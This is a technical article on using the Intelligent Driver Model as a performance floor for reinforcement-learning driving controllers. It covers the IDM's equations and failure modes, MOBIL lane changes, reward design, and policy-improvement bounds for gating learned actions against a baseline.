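# Using the Intelligent Driver Model as a safety floor for reinforcement-learning driving controllers

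## The driving task, the learner and what a performance floor means

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a short formula that calculates how hard a car accelerates or brakes when following another car. Its inputs are the car's own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the rate at which that gap is closing. Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published it in 2000 in a study of congested traffic, and traffic researchers have used it in simulations ever since.

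Reinforcement learning is another way to choose this number. A program tries out ways of driving, usually in a simulator, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. The result may drive better than the formula or much worse, and it is hard to know in advance which. Several research groups have therefore combined the two, aiming for a system that never does worse than the formula alone. This intended minimum is the floor. The fixed, readable set of rules that supplies it, whether the IDM or another, is the baseline policy.

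### Following a car, and measuring how well it goes

*Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calls car following the most frequent driving scenario. *Car-Following Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) notes that adaptive cruise control in production cars already relies on simple versions of it. The controlled car, called the ego car, must adjust its speed to keep a safe gap to the car ahead without making the gap longer than necessary, because long gaps mean fewer cars per lane per hour. Some studies add lane changes, for which the IDM is usually paired with MOBIL, a rule that weighs the ego car's gain in acceleration against the braking it imposes on other cars.

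If an ego car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 24 metres behind a car travelling at 16, its time gap is 1.2 seconds, the time it needs to cover those 24 metres at its present speed. Standardland, a Czech site on technical standards, gives the same definition for adaptive cruise control, clearance divided by speed. UN Regulation No. 157, which Lexploria reproduces, sets the legal minimum following distance of an automated lane-keeping system as present speed times a minimum time gap. Time headway is the time between the front car passing a point and the ego car passing it, so it also includes the front car's length. With a five-metre car ahead, the headway in this example is 1.45 seconds.

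Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 24-metre gap closing at 4 metres per second gives 6 seconds. Zhu and colleagues found danger thresholds between 1.5 and 5 seconds in the literature. Time to collision should be used alongside the time gap because it misses the danger of following too closely at a matched speed. Two cars a couple of metres apart at motorway speed have an infinite time to collision as long as their speeds match. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is a proxy for comfort because passengers feel it as lurching.

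Two further measures describe a whole drive. Collision rate is the share of test drives with a crash, and success rate is the share that complete the task. Researchers define completing the task differently.

### Learning by trial and error

The same example illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The state is what the learner observes, here a speed of 20 metres per second, a gap of 24 metres and a closing speed of 4 metres per second. The action is an acceleration, which Zhu and colleagues limit to between −3 and 3 m/s². A policy is any rule that maps states to actions, so the IDM and a trained neural network are both policies. Suppose the policy outputs −2 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the ego car is travelling at 19.8 metres per second and, if the car ahead has held its speed, the gap is 23.6 metres. The policy then maps this new state to another acceleration.

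Each step also earns a reward, a number computed by a formula that the designer chose. Zhu and colleagues add up three terms:

- Safety counts for nothing while time to collision is above 7 seconds. Below that it is the logarithm of time to collision over 7, which plunges as a crash comes near. Here it is −0.154.
- Efficiency peaks at a headway of about 1.3 seconds, because the team fitted this term to the spacing of real drivers on a Californian freeway. At 1.45 seconds it is worth 0.626.
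- Comfort subtracts the square of the jerk divided by 3,600. Going from no braking to −2 m/s² in a tenth of a second is a jerk of 20 m/s³ and costs 0.111.

The step earns about 0.36. Braking more gently would have earned more at this step, and perhaps much less five seconds later.

The return, which determines that trade-off, is the discounted sum of rewards over the drive, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Zhu and colleagues use 0.99 with ten decisions a second, so a reward ten seconds away counts 37% as much as the same reward received now.

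The last term is the action value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Braking at −2 m/s² therefore has a different value if a careful driver takes over afterwards than if a reckless one does. Most floors rely on comparing the action value of the learned action with that of the baseline's action, and whether the comparison guarantees anything depends on the policy used to define the values. In practice, a neural network estimates these values from experience, and the estimates can be wrong.

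The method can work with a small network and a modest amount of data. Zhu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 30 units on 1,341 stretches of recorded car following. Its minimum time to collision fell below 5 seconds in 8% of cases, compared with 35% for the human drivers.

### Why engineers want something underneath

A few settings, such as desired speed and minimum gap, determine everything the IDM does, and an engineer can work out its response to any situation on paper. Nobody can do that from a neural network's weights. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trace the danger of a learned policy to two causes. Finite training data cannot cover every driving situation, so some will always be new to the policy. The network may also fit its training data poorly. *A Comprehensive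 Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers work in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and lists verifiable safety guarantees as an open challenge.

More training is not a dependable remedy. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (2023) gave as its motivation that extra data do not always improve a learned driver. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) ran an existing driving policy through 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs. The policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. They then retrained the whole policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on scenarios that it had handled unsafely. Retraining fixed 45.5% of the 244 failures, but the policy stayed safe in only 59.5% of the 1,464 scenarios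 that had been safe before.

That makes roughly 726 unsafe scenarios in total, about three times the original number. Training only on failures makes this kind of forgetting more likely, and a mixed training set might have done less damage. The retrained policy still scored higher on efficiency, but lower on risk, comfort and compliance, so measuring efficiency alone would have shown an improvement.

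### Four uses of a baseline

Researchers use a baseline policy in four ways, and the word "floor" promises something different in each.

In the loosest sense, a performance floor is a score that the learned policy must beat before it is adopted. In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021), the learned policy outscored the IDM on the reward function it was trained on, as expected, and also on a measure of fit that had shaped its training only indirectly. This kind of comparison happens once, over a chosen set of drives. If the learned policy wins, the IDM has no further part in the driving and cannot help in unfamiliar situations.

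A gate keeps the baseline controller available and tests at each step whether the car should execute the learned action or the baseline action. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, let the learned policy act only where the rule-based one seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned one is high. Zhou and colleagues state the aim formally as a requirement that, in every state, the value of the executed action should be at least the value of the baseline action. They train an ensemble, several networks that learn the same task separately, and count how many rate the learned action higher, so the gate is only as reliable as the networks' estimates.

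The baseline can also serve as a teacher. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, recorded 200 drives by a simple rule-based overtaking controller and mixed them into the learner's experience. The recordings supplied 60% of the training samples at first and none after 1,000 episodes. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, used the IDM with MOBIL as a second teacher alongside a human, and during training executed whichever teacher's action had the higher estimated value. They described the result as a performance floor that holds even when the human teaches badly.

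In the remaining arrangement, the baseline issues the command and the learner may only adjust it. A residual policy does this by adding a learned correction to the baseline's output. If the correction has a hard limit, the car's acceleration can differ from the baseline's by at most that limit. This controls the outcome only indirectly, because errors in acceleration build up over time. An error of 1 m/s² held for three seconds adds 3 m/s of speed and uses up 4.5 metres of gap. A safety filter instead starts with the learner's action, and replaces or limits it if it could lead to a collision under stated assumptions.

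Real systems mix these uses. Guan and Li froze their original policy and added a learned correction, with a gate that applies it only in states that appear unsafe in the long run but still recoverable. This version repaired 48.0% of the unsafe scenarios and kept 99.1% of the safe ones safe. Their frozen base was the existing driving policy, not the IDM, but the same design can use the IDM as its base.

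### A floor under which measure?

Each of these uses needs a performance measure, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Huang and colleagues tested many drivers in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. The reward there increases with metres of progress and with speed, and arriving adds 20 points. A separate safety violation count increases by one for each time step in which the ego car hits something. A single long scrape can count several times, so this is not a collision rate.

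| Driver | Average return | Success rate | Safety violation per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with MOBIL | 206 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| PPO-Lag (reinforcement learning with a constraint on collision cost) | 233 | 0.28 | 1.61 |
| PPO-RS (reinforcement learning with extra reward for guidance) | 277 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| HACO (learning from human takeovers) | 341 | 0.82 | 1.45 |
| Behaviour cloning (copying recorded human drives) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 |

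If the floor is the IDM's average return, PPO-Lag passes it, even though it reaches its destination slightly less often than the IDM and has more than three times as many safety violations. HACO clearly beats the IDM on return and success but still has about three times as many violations. Behaviour cloning has the fewest violations in the table because its car travels only eight metres on average. Each experiment ran only three to five times, and some spreads are wide. PPO-Lag's lead on return is well within the noise, and HACO's violation figure has a standard deviation of 0.98. The gap between PPO-RS and the IDM on violations is too large for noise to explain.

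The overtaking study by Zhang and colleagues shows the same trade-off between success and collisions on a smaller scale. Two slow cars boxed in the ego car, and success meant getting past them. The plain reinforcement-learning controller had 0% success and 0% collisions because it stayed behind the slow cars for the whole drive. Adding recordings of the rule-based controller raised success to 100% and collisions to 5%. A drive that crashed after overtaking still counted as a success, so the two figures can overlap. The 5% had a spread of about 30 percentage points and would be weak evidence alone. Adding a second form of guidance, a penalty early in training for straying from the rule-based controller's choices, gave 100% success with no collisions, so higher success does not have to bring more collisions.

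Penalizing collisions in the reward can avoid the conflict by making a floor on return a floor on safety as well, but only if the penalty is large enough. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found that in published work it almost never was. For nine reward functions, they could compare a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. Seven gave the crash the higher return. They then calculated how often a car could crash before its average return dropped below that of staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, though one came from a racing game, where safe driving isn't expected.

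Invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a completed 10-kilometre trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway earns −50, which is 50 for the distance covered minus a penalty of 100. One completed trip then offsets two crashes. Those three trips cover 20 kilometres, so a car that crashes every 10 kilometres on average scores the same as one that stays parked. Moving the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres would require a penalty of about 10 million. With a penalty of only 100, a gate that compares action values can select the more dangerous action even when its value estimates are exact.

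One reason to keep the crash penalty small is that a beginner that loses millions of points for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably, or raising the penalty step by step to its true weight. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) still lists combining safety, comfort and efficiency into one number among the problems of reinforcement learning for driving.

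## How the Intelligent Driver Model works and where it fails

The IDM began as a tool for studying traffic jams. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing examined about 100 traffic breakdowns on German freeways. They reproduced the same patterns of congestion by simulating identical individual cars, varying only the time gap to represent different bottlenecks. This was good evidence that the model could reproduce congestion, but it did not test whether any individual car drives safely. According to *Beyond corridor averages* (2026), the IDM is now the most widely used continuous-time car-following model.

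The label "physics-based" comes from this origin and from the form of the equation, which treats a car somewhat like a particle, with one term pushing it forward and another repelling it from the car ahead. When the gap is small and the speeds match, the repulsion is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and Treiber and colleagues liken it to the Coulomb force between electric charges. But the equation does not describe the engine, tyres or road surface, and most of its parameters represent a driver's preferences. *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* uses the more careful term "physics-oriented".

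### The two equations

The acceleration is

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s∗/s)²]

where v is the ego car's speed, s the gap from bumper to bumper, and s∗ the gap the car would like to have at this moment:

s∗ = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here Δv is the closing speed, positive when the ego car is catching up. The other symbols are settings:

- v₀ is the desired speed on an empty road.
- T is the desired time gap.
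- s₀ is the gap to keep at a standstill.
- a is the maximum acceleration.
- b is the comfortable braking rate, written as a positive number.
- δ controls how acceleration fades as the car nears v₀, and is almost always 4.

On an empty road, the last term of the first equation vanishes, so the car pulls away at acceleration a and stops accelerating when it reaches speed v₀. In traffic, the last term dominates. It grows with the square of the ratio of desired to actual gap, so it is four times as large when the gap is half the desired length as when the gap equals the desired length.

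The desired gap has a fixed part s₀, a part vT that grows with speed, and a part that depends on the closing speed. This last part makes the ego car brake early for slower traffic. It turns negative when the car ahead is pulling away, which shortens the desired gap.

The IDM can represent different kinds of drivers, depending on its parameter values. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) suggests values for several driving styles. Zhang and colleagues used quite different values for the surrounding traffic in their overtaking study.

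| Setting | Original, 2000 | Normal | Timid | Aggressive | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ (km/h) | 120 | 120 | 100 | 140 | 45 |
| Time gap T (s) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Standstill gap s₀ (m) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 0.73 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Comfortable braking b (m/s²) | 1.67 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

### A worked case

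Suppose the ego car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 40 metres behind a car travelling at 20 m/s. The ego car's settings are v₀ = 33.3 m/s, T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s².

- The desired gap is 2 + 37.5 + 125/(2√3), or about 75.6 metres.
- The free-road part of the formula contributes 1.5 × [1 − (25/33.3)⁴] = 1.0 m/s² of acceleration.
- The repulsion contributes 1.5 × (75.6/40)² = 5.4 m/s² of braking.

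The car therefore brakes at about 4.3 m/s², more than twice its "comfortable" rate. If the leader held its speed, braking at a constant Δv²/(2s) = 0.31 m/s² would just avoid contact. If the leader braked to a stop at 8 m/s², it would need 25 metres, and the ego car would have to brake at 4.8 m/s² throughout to stop behind it. The IDM's braking rate is much closer to 4.8 than to 0.31 m/s². *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) explains that the braking term is meant to prevent a crash even if the leader suddenly brakes to a standstill.

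How hard the IDM brakes depends heavily on its settings. In the same situation, the aggressive driver in the table brakes at 1.7 m/s² and the timid one at 7.4 m/s². A low b makes the car tend to start slowing sooner, but it also makes the car brake harder if it is already too close, so b does not cap the braking. Readers can learn little from a study that reports beating "the IDM", or falling back on it, unless it gives these settings.

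### Braking for something stationary

The "intelligent" part of the model is easiest to see when the obstacle ahead is stationary. The closing speed equals the car's own speed, and at high speed the third part of the desired gap outweighs the other two. To stop just in time, the car needs a constant deceleration of b_k = v²/(2s). Using only the third part in the acceleration equation gives a braking rate of b_k²/b.

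With a comfortable deceleration of b = 2 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s that is 200 metres from the obstacle needs to brake at 1 m/s² to stop in time, and the model brakes at 0.5. At 50 metres the car needs 4 m/s² and the model brakes at 8. Under this rule the required deceleration b_k changes at the rate (v·b_k/s)(1 − b_k/b), so it rises towards b when below it and falls towards b when above it. The car therefore brakes less than it needs to when there is room, and more than it needs to in an emergency until b_k is back near b. The square in the braking term is essential because, as Treiber and colleagues note, the model would produce collisions with an exponent of 1 or less.

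The two smaller parts of the desired gap make the model brake more cautiously. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* gives the example of a car travelling at 50 km/h, 50 metres from a traffic light that has just turned amber. Braking at a constant 1.9 m/s² would stop the car at the line, but the full formula starts braking at 3.6 m/s² and eases to about 2 m/s² after two seconds.

### The gap in steady traffic

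When every car holds the same speed, both Δv and dv/dt are zero. The first equation becomes 1 − (v/v₀)^δ = (s∗/s)², with s∗ reduced to s₀ + vT. Solving for s gives the equilibrium gap:

s_e = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)^δ)

In slow traffic the equilibrium gap is close to s₀ + vT, so T largely determines how many cars a lane can carry. Near the desired speed the denominator shrinks and the gap grows without limit. In the worked case, the equilibrium gap is 34 metres at 20 m/s and 80 metres at 30 m/s. At 30 m/s the actual time gap is therefore 2.7 seconds, longer than the 1.5 seconds set by T.

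In the worked case, the ego car's 40-metre gap was therefore already longer than the gap it would eventually settle at behind a leader driving at 20 m/s. Slowing to the leader's speed within the spare 5.7 metres takes a constant deceleration of 2.2 m/s². The ego car brakes at 4.3 m/s², about twice that, and the extra braking guards against a manoeuvre the leader has not made.

### Changing lanes with MOBIL

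The IDM has no opinion about lanes, and MOBIL supplies one with very little extra machinery. The name stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". It runs the car-following formula twice for each car that the change would affect, once for the present arrangement and once for the arrangement after the change, and compares the accelerations. *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) gives the incentive criterion as

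(ã_c − a_c) + p · [(ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o)] > Δa_th

where the tilde marks accelerations after the change. The letter c stands for the ego car, n for the car that would end up behind it in the new lane, and o for the car now behind it in the old one. The threshold Δa_th prevents changes that gain almost nothing. The politeness factor p sets how much the other drivers' losses count. At 1 they count as much as the ego car's own gain and at 0 they do not count at all. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) points out that a negative p makes the driver aggressive, since braking imposed on others then counts as a benefit.

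MOBIL first applies a safety criterion, ã_n ≥ −b_safe, which means the new follower must not have to brake harder than b_safe. Kesting and colleagues put b_safe at about 4 m/s².

Suppose the left lane in the worked case is empty ahead of the ego car. Changing lanes would take the ego car from braking at 4.3 m/s² to accelerating at 1.0 m/s², a gain of about 5.4 m/s². A car with the same settings is approaching in that lane at 30 m/s. If it is 60 metres back, the change would make it brake at 2.9 m/s², so MOBIL allows the move, which easily meets the incentive criterion even at p = 1. If it is 50 metres back, it would have to brake at 4.4 m/s², so the change fails the safety criterion, although it still meets the incentive criterion.

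*Agents for Traffic Simulation* states that lane changes cause no crashes as long as the car-following model is crash-free. This condition is hard to meet on a real road. The ego car uses the IDM to predict how the follower will brake, but it has to estimate the follower's settings, and the human driver may take a second to react.

### What "collision-free" assumes

Treiber and colleagues described the model as accident-free in 2000. Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues gave a formal proof in *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (2021). They showed that if a car starts more than a certain minimum distance behind its leader, the gap never falls below that distance, however the leader drives, provided the leader does not reverse and the equations still have a solution.

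The theorem guarantees only that the cars do not touch. With the original settings and a top speed of 120 km/h, the guaranteed gap is less than a millimetre, although real gaps would normally be far larger. The theorem also assumes that the car measures speeds and distances exactly and without delay, adjusts its acceleration continuously, and can brake as hard as the formula requires.

Kesting and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that traffic models of this type assume rational drivers programmed to avoid collisions, so crashes in the simulations have no explanatory or predictive power. A baseline for a learned controller has to meet a stricter standard, because it may take over in a situation that it would never have got into by itself. For example, an IDM car is seldom ten metres behind another at motorway speed, but a learned policy might hand over control in that position.

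### Delay and time steps

*Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation* tested the effect of late reactions by simulating a platoon of 100 IDM cars with a desired time gap of 1.5 seconds, behind a lead car that slowed gently from 15.3 to 14.0 m/s. With reaction times of up to 0.8 seconds, the disturbance died out along the platoon. Longer delays made it grow from car to car, and still longer ones caused crashes. The paper concludes that the IDM, like similar models, produces unrealistic motion and crashes at realistic human reaction times of about a second.

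An automated system that senses and acts within a few tenths of a second would be inside the stable range for this test. However, the disturbance was mild, and the simulated drivers made no errors in judging distance or speed.

The same paper proposes a fix called the Human Driver Model. It gives the IDM predictions of the current gap and the car's own speed, extrapolated over the reaction time, instead of outdated measurements. It also adds up the repulsion from several cars ahead. When each driver took account of five cars, the platoon stayed stable up to a delay of 1.3 seconds, and crashes began only above 1.8 seconds, which is longer than the time between successive cars. An automated car can respond to several cars in this way only if it can detect those beyond the one directly in front.

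A computer also adds delay because it acts in steps. In the platoon simulations, updating every 2 seconds had about the same effect as a reaction time of 1 second, and below 0.2 seconds the step length made practically no difference. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* puts the longest numerically stable step at roughly half the time gap T, or 0.75 seconds in the worked case.

Researchers differ on how to calculate each step. Treiber and Kanagaraj (2014) favour the ballistic update in *Comparing Numerical Integration Schemes for Time-Continuous Car-Following Models*. This method holds acceleration constant for the length of the step. According to *Beyond corridor averages*, a second study also found it more accurate and efficient than other methods. Jin (2025) objects in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* that explicit schemes can produce a collision with a stopped car even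 when the continuous model does not. Jin prefers to update the speed first and then move the car at the new speed for the whole step.

One side judges the methods by accuracy and the other by whether they guarantee against collisions. At 4.3 m/s² and ten updates a second, the methods differ by about two centimetres of travel per step. A real car that holds a braking command for a tenth of a second moves as the ballistic update describes, so Jin's method does more to prevent collisions in simulation than on the road.

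### Limited brakes

Kesting and colleagues take 8 m/s² as the hardest braking that is physically possible. Capping the formula's braking at that value causes few problems by itself. With b = 2 m/s², a car approaching a stationary obstacle brakes at the full 8 m/s² once stopping in time requires 4 m/s², and it will still stop in time as long as the required rate is below 8 m/s².

Albeaik and colleagues give an example in which a cap on braking leads to a collision. The follower is travelling at 5 m/s, 1.5 metres behind a car that is just moving off, and can brake at only 1 m/s². It drives through the leader. At that rate it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so no controller could have prevented the collision, which is due more to the starting position than to the IDM.

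Capping braking below b is more dangerous, because the IDM delays hard braking until the required deceleration is close to b. By then, a car that cannot brake that hard may be unable to slow down in time. Reinforcement-learning experiments with restricted actions can easily create this problem. Zhang and colleagues' learner, for instance, could choose only accelerations of −1, 0 or 1 m/s². They used the IDM only for the other traffic, but an IDM baseline with b = 2 m/s² would lose the property that makes it a plausible floor if it were limited to that range.

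### Sudden cut-ins

When another car changes lanes in front of the ego car, the gap shrinks suddenly. Kesting and colleagues simulated this in 2009 with both cars at 80 km/h and a new gap of ten metres, which is uncomfortable but not critical because the gap isn't closing. With their settings, the raw IDM formula gives a deceleration of about 16 m/s², and the simulated car braked at its limit of 8 m/s². The team regarded such braking as unacceptable in a real cruise-control system, and it also endangers any car following closely behind.

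Their repair starts from a more optimistic estimate, the constant-acceleration heuristic. It asks how hard the car must brake to avoid contact if the leader keeps its present acceleration. For a leader at steady speed the answer is −Δv²/(2s), the 0.31 m/s² of the worked case. Whenever the IDM would brake harder than this estimate, the enhanced model replaces its command with

(1 − c) · a_IDM + c · [a_CAH + b · tanh((a_IDM − a_CAH)/b)]

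where a_CAH is the optimistic estimate and c is a "coolness factor", usually 0.99. The tanh function levels off at −1, so the bracket can never fall more than b below the estimate. In the worked case this reduces the braking from 4.3 to 2.3 m/s².

In the mild cut-in, the enhanced model never braked harder than 2 m/s², and its speed fell to 69 km/h, compared with 68 km/h for the original. In a dangerous version, the ego car was travelling 30 km/h faster than the car that cut in. Both models began by braking almost as hard as possible. The original came within 5.5 metres of the other car, and the enhanced model came within 4 metres.

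The enhanced model trades some safety margin for comfort by assuming that the car ahead will not brake suddenly. It never brakes harder than the original model, so the proof that the original avoids crashes does not apply to it, and the evidence that it avoids them comes from simulation. Kesting and colleagues report that a version with further, confidential additions has run in real test cars.

The model also brakes too hard when the ego car is above its desired speed, for example because the speed limit has just dropped or a learned policy has been speeding. At twice the desired speed, the free-road term alone produces braking of 15 times a. If a car is travelling at 120 km/h and its desired speed falls to 80, the model with normal settings brakes at 5.7 m/s² on an empty road. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* fixes this by using −b · [1 − (v₀/v)^δ] above the desired speed, which reduces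 the braking to 1.6 m/s² in the same case.

### Negative speeds

The original equations allow a car to reverse. If it is stationary and its gap s is shorter than the standstill gap s₀, its acceleration is a · [1 − (s₀/s)²], which is negative, so it backs away from the car ahead. Albeaik and colleagues showed that the speed can diverge to minus infinity in finite time. In one simulation with a starting gap of one metre, this took about a second.

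The runaway depends on unusual settings. The simulated car had a desired speed of 1 m/s. With a standstill gap s₀ of 2 metres and a time gap of 1.6 seconds, the team's general proof applies only to desired speeds below about 1.2 m/s. Ordinary reversing doesn't require such settings. It can happen when the gap is shorter than s₀, which a cut-in at a junction can easily cause.

Simulation packages such as SUMO and Aimsun deal with this by clipping impossible values. Albeaik and colleagues object that a clipped model may no longer have the properties that anyone proved for the original. They compared several repairs:

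- Treating negative speeds as zero keeps the car in place, but the hidden speed variable goes on falling while the car stands still. The car then waits too long before moving off, because the variable first has to climb back to zero.
- Fading out the repulsion at very low speed lets the car start promptly. At exactly zero speed, however, this version always commands full acceleration. With the team's fade-out threshold of 0.1 m/s, a car waiting 1.5 metres behind a stationary one would creep towards it at about 5 centimetres per second.
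- Setting the acceleration to zero whenever the car is stationary and closer than s₀ avoids both problems and needs no extra tuning.

The last rule is the obvious choice for a baseline. With it, the equations provably have a unique solution in which the car never reverses, provided the leader does not stop and start endlessly.

### Safe, but not very human

Jin examined whether standard car-following models are both safe and human-like. Under Jin's principles, a following car should keep a minimum spacing, never travel backwards, respect the speed limit and a minimum time gap, and accelerate and brake within comfortable bounds. It should also be able to stop within vτ′ + v²/(2β), the distance covered during a reaction time τ′ plus the distance needed to brake at a comfortable rate β. Jin then traced each model's approach to a stationary car in the phase plane, a diagram in which each point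 is a combination of speed and spacing and arrows show how that combination changes.

None of the models satisfied every principle. Newell's model, one of the simplest, keeps its spacing but can produce braking of 18.75 m/s². Capping the braking at a comfortable rate causes collisions, because at 30 m/s the model starts to brake only when the spacing is down to 55 metres. The simplified version of Gipps's model that Jin examined can require the square root of a negative number when cars are closer than their preferred spacing.

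The IDM kept the minimum spacing in Jin's simulations but broke two other principles. The first was the ban on reversing. Near the stopping point, the model's path in the phase plane spirals, so the speed swings slightly below zero before the car comes to rest. Jin's equations imply that this happens whenever T² is less than 2s₀/a, as it is in the original settings and the worked case. With the original settings, each swing is about a twentieth the size of the one before, so the fault is small, and a rule against negative speed removes it.

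The second was stopping distance. From 120 km/h the IDM car began to slow more than 1,000 metres before the stationary car, whereas the comfortable stopping distance is about 366 metres. Jin warns that slowing this early does not fit traffic signals, which are timed for normal human braking, and that unexpected behaviour can lead other drivers into rear-end collisions. The comparison is a little harsh, because at 1,000 metres the formula slows a car at full speed by only about 0.2 m/s², which is closer to easing off the accelerator than to braking.

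Early braking also depends on detecting the stationary car from that far away. If it comes into view only 150 metres ahead, the same formula gives a deceleration of about 10 m/s², although a steady 3.7 m/s² would be enough to stop. In a companion paper, Jin proposes a new model that plans its braking explicitly, to fix the faults found in the IDM and the other models.

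## When choosing the better of two actions guarantees a floor

The IDM brakes hard after a harmless cut-in and starts slowing a kilometre before a stationary car, so a learned policy has room to do better. The obvious way to do so is to compare the learned acceleration with the IDM's at every step and execute the better one. Whether the whole drive then goes at least as well as an IDM drive depends on what "better" means, and the policy improvement theorem provides a definition that guarantees this. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) call the theorem one of the fundamental results of the field in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* and attribute it to Bellman.

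### The policy improvement theorem

Write b(s) for the baseline policy's action in state s, and V_b(s) for the expected return when the baseline drives from s onwards. Q_b(s, a) is the action value when the baseline drives after the first action, so Q_b(s, b(s)) = V_b(s). Let π be the combined system, which executes sometimes the learned action and sometimes the baseline's. Suppose that in every state

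Q_b(s, π(s)) ≥ Q_b(s, b(s)).

Then V_π(s) ≥ V_b(s) in every state, so the combined system never has a lower expected return than the baseline.

The proof hands over the baseline's decisions one at a time. By assumption, letting π choose the first action and the baseline all the others costs nothing:

V_b(s₀) ≤ Q_b(s₀, π(s₀)) = E[r₀ + γV_b(s₁)]

The same inequality holds at s₁, at s₂ and so on, which gives

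V_b(s₀) ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V_b(s₂)] ≤ … ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = V_π(s₀).

After n steps the leftover term is γⁿV_b(sₙ), which shrinks to zero because rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.

The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves the theorem for a policy that always takes the action with the highest value. A gate only has to choose an action that is no worse than the baseline's. The learned policy can be anything and could even be an untrained network whose actions the gate mostly rejects. But the inequality has to hold in every state the system reaches, including those the baseline would never reach alone.

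### Estimation errors and a margin

Suppose the neural network's estimates of Q_b are never off by more than ε, and the gate executes the learned action only if its estimated value exceeds the baseline action's by at least a margin m. In the worst case, the network overestimates the learned action's value by ε and underestimates the baseline action's by ε, so the learned action is worse by 2ε − m.

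The lecture notes *Performance Difference Lemma* derive an identity that adds up the cost of many such steps:

V_π(s₀) − V_b(s₀) = E[Σ γᵗ (Q_b(sₜ, aₜ) − V_b(sₜ))]

where the states and actions are those of a drive under π. Each term is zero when the gate executes the baseline action, and at least m − 2ε when it executes the learned one. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), the loss against the baseline is at most

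max(0, 2ε − m) / (1 − γ).

With no margin, the penalty is 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε when γ = 0.99. A margin of 2ε reduces the penalty to zero and restores the floor. Barreto and colleagues give the same 2ε/(1 − γ) penalty for a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value.

A drive can lose the full 200ε if, at every step, the learned action yields 2ε less reward than the baseline's and changes nothing else, while the network's errors exactly offset the difference. Real errors would partly cancel, and a gate that opens on one step in ten would reduce the loss to roughly a tenth. Errors that inflate both values equally do no harm. Even so, the bound can easily be too loose to guarantee anything. In the left-turn task of Zhou and colleagues, returns lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.995, so the bound permits losing the entire return once ε reaches 0.0025.

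The margin also rejects some real improvements. An action is certain to pass only if it is truly better by 4ε, and few actions are that much better when the controller makes ten decisions a second. The calculation assumes that the baseline takes over again after each action, so an extra 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second changes the speed by only 0.1 m/s. Comparing whole manoeuvres of a second or two would give larger differences, but the gate could then react less often.

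### Values that belong to another policy

Suppose the ego car is behind a slow lorry. Staying there earns a return of 6. Pulling out to overtake earns 10 if the learned policy completes the manoeuvre, but only 4 if the baseline takes over halfway, because the baseline brakes and drops back.

A gate that uses the baseline's action values rates pulling out at 4, so the car stays behind the lorry, which keeps the floor of 6 but misses the possible 10. A gate that uses the learned policy's values rates pulling out at 10 and lets the car pull out. If a separate check for unfamiliar states then returns control to the baseline halfway, the drive earns 4, which is below the floor. Both estimates were correct, but the 10 applied only if the car kept following the learned policy.

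Barreto and colleagues prove that a system can safely use the values of several policies if it calculates each policy's values assuming that policy keeps driving, and always takes the action with the highest value under any policy. If the values are exact, the system performs at least as well as every policy in the set. In the example, the system would pull out. Halfway past, continuing would still have a value of 10 and braking a value of 4, so the system would finish overtaking. The guarantee no longer holds if an additional rule can interrupt the system.

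It therefore matters how a study trains its value network. Zhou and colleagues train theirs towards the baseline's values by assuming that the baseline chooses the next action. The same question arises for the performance floor that Huang and colleagues claim for their method of choosing between two teachers.

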